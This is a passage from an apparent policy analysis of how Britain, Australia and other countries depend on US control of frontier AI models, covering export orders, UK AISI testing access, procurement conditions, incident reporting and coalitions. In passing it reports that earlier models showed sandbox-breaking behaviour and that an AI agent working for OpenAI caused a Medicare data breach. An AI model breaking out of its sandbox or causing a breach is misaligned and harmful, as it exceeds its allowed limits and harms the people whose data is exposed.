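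On June 26, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5. The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*.

Foreign customers had lost access to the models for over two weeks, and their governments had no say in it. The Spokesman-Review's *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order* reported that Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the U.S. order "a massive wake-up call" for anyone who had hoped Washington would not use this leverage.

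### Britain loses early access and regains it

Britain has more expertise than any other country without a frontier developer of its own, but its voluntary arrangements with American companies proved fragile in September. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on September 1 without giving it to UK AISI, as the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee. ANI's *Build machines that serve us* quotes his explanation that, according to Anthropic, no organization outside the United States had access to the model. De Zoete added that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

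By September 9, some people in Britain feared that only Washington would get to review frontier models, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). On September 24, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until US agencies had reviewed them. The White House wanted time to secure American systems first, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* noted that a British official had confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

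Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes a senior American official as saying that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". That seems inconsistent with the institute's early access to GPT-6 Astra, unless US agencies had already finished reviewing that model. It is also unclear whether the request explains Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1 three weeks earlier.

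Infosecurity Magazine later wrote that the administration had "blocked" access, but the other reports describe a request, which the companies could in principle have refused. Anthropic had good reason to comply, because it had lost two products in June as a result of a government letter.

The administration then reversed itself. The Telegraph reported the change on October 11, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, confirmed that testing had resumed. He had lobbied American officials and developers for weeks, including at a gathering in Scotland and at the United Nations. UK AISI tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before Anthropic released it on November 9, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*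 (2026).

*Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. For Mythos 5.1, the gap was at least 40 days, counting from the model's release.

A British law requiring tests before sale would probably not have helped with Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was not offering the model in Britain and there was no sale to forbid. A law would help more with a model that a company wants to sell widely, because the company could tell Washington how much money it was losing while British testing was delayed. But if Washington still refused to allow the testing, Britain would have to waive its own rule or go without the model.

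### Harm that crosses the border anyway

A country that fully controls its own market is still exposed to models it has not admitted. If it bans an open-weight model, its banks and cloud companies will obey, but the ban won't stop criminals abroad from using the model. The country also can't count on the US government to have checked the model first, because the White House's August review process applies only to closed models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026).

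Inspectors with no powers in a developer's country also cannot check how the developer uses its models internally. The agent in the Medicare breach was working for OpenAI, so a ban on selling the model in Australia would not have prevented the breach. Narayan said in October that a breach of Britain's defenses seemed "likely, if not inevitable", LBC reported.

Market access still gives Australia some leverage over OpenAI after such a breach. OpenAI wants to keep selling there, and a law could require it, as a condition of doing so, to give prompt notice of any incident affecting Australians, wherever the model was running. This would have given OpenAI a reason to do more than write to a general inbox, though it could not have prevented the breach.

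### Options for dependent countries

Allies can share the work of testing. In May 2026 the British and Australian institutes agreed to collaborate on evaluation methods and exchange research findings, according to AISI. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that several other national institutes already use Inspect, the British institute's open-source testing software. Sharing means a small institute does not have to build every test itself, and no company can stop the partners from testing an open-weight model. But sharing does not secure access to closed models, and in September Britain had no findings of its own on Mythos 5.1 to share with Australia.

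Governments can also set conditions as customers, usually without a new law. A health ministry could refuse to buy a model unless an independent evaluator had tested it and the supplier promised to report incidents within days. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that UK AISI help define such requirements for critical infrastructure, and that Britain's accreditation service certify the companies that check compliance. These conditions apply only to services the state buys, though a supplier may find it simpler to offer the same terms to everyone.

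The think tank IPPR wants the British government to buy technology as a single customer and to write a right to switch suppliers into its contracts. IPPR's *Public sector worryingly dependent on US tech* reports that only 15% of £19.2 billion in spending with the government's 150 largest technology suppliers went to fully British companies. A right to switch protects a hospital from one supplier's prices or failures, but much less from an American export order if every comparable model is also American.

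A duty to report incidents places little burden on a developer, so it is relatively easy to impose. Reports can warn other potential victims and give regulators a record of what goes wrong, but they come too late to prevent the first harm. They also depend on someone noticing the incident. Neal Swaelens, who runs the security company Manifold Security, told Infosecurity Magazine that reporting rules will have little effect unless companies also monitor their agents as they run. OpenAI took about two months to discover the Medicare breach, and no reporting deadline would have started before then.

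Domestic computing capacity does more to protect a country from losing access to foreign models than to help it regulate them. A country with its own data centers can keep public services running on open-weight models if the US government cuts off access to closed ones. Nobody can recall a copy the country has already downloaded, which makes open-weight models hard to regulate but useful in a cut-off. However, the services might have to use a weaker model, and many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, which worries security officials.

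Building a frontier model at home is far more expensive. After the June order, a member of the House of Lords who advises the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national AI institute, called for a sovereign British model, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. The British government set up a £500 million Sovereign AI Fund in April. That is about $670 million, or 13% to 22% of the price of one cluster of 100,000 AI chips. Researchers at the University of Surrey consider direct competition with the United States and China nearly impossible.

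Only 32 countries have specialized AI data centers, and American and Chinese companies operate more than 90% of them, according to an Oxford study cited in *The UK's AI strategy is missing one crucial piece*, a TechRadar opinion article by an employee of a computing company. An American company may therefore control a data center even if it is in Britain.

Joint rules would increase a small country's leverage the most. Five countries like the one in the example would together be worth $2.5 billion a year to the developer, more than the roughly $2 billion cost of pausing its training run, so it would comply provided that all five also threatened to block its older models. But each country would be tempted to act alone to get the newest model first, and negotiating common rules could take years. Prime Minister Andy Burnham called in September for a single set of global standards, and Trump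 dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme", Business Standard reported.

Such a coalition could not by itself overcome an American export order, because the developer would still need Washington's permission to serve the coalition's members. To get that permission, they would need to control something the United States wants. IPPR's *Locked in* concludes that Britain is unlikely to control such a chokepoint alone and should join other middle powers. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that produce the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies make much of the memory that AI chips need. A threat to withhold these might make Washington hesitate before another cut-off, but if the coalition carried it out, ASML and the Korean manufacturers would lose some of their best customers.
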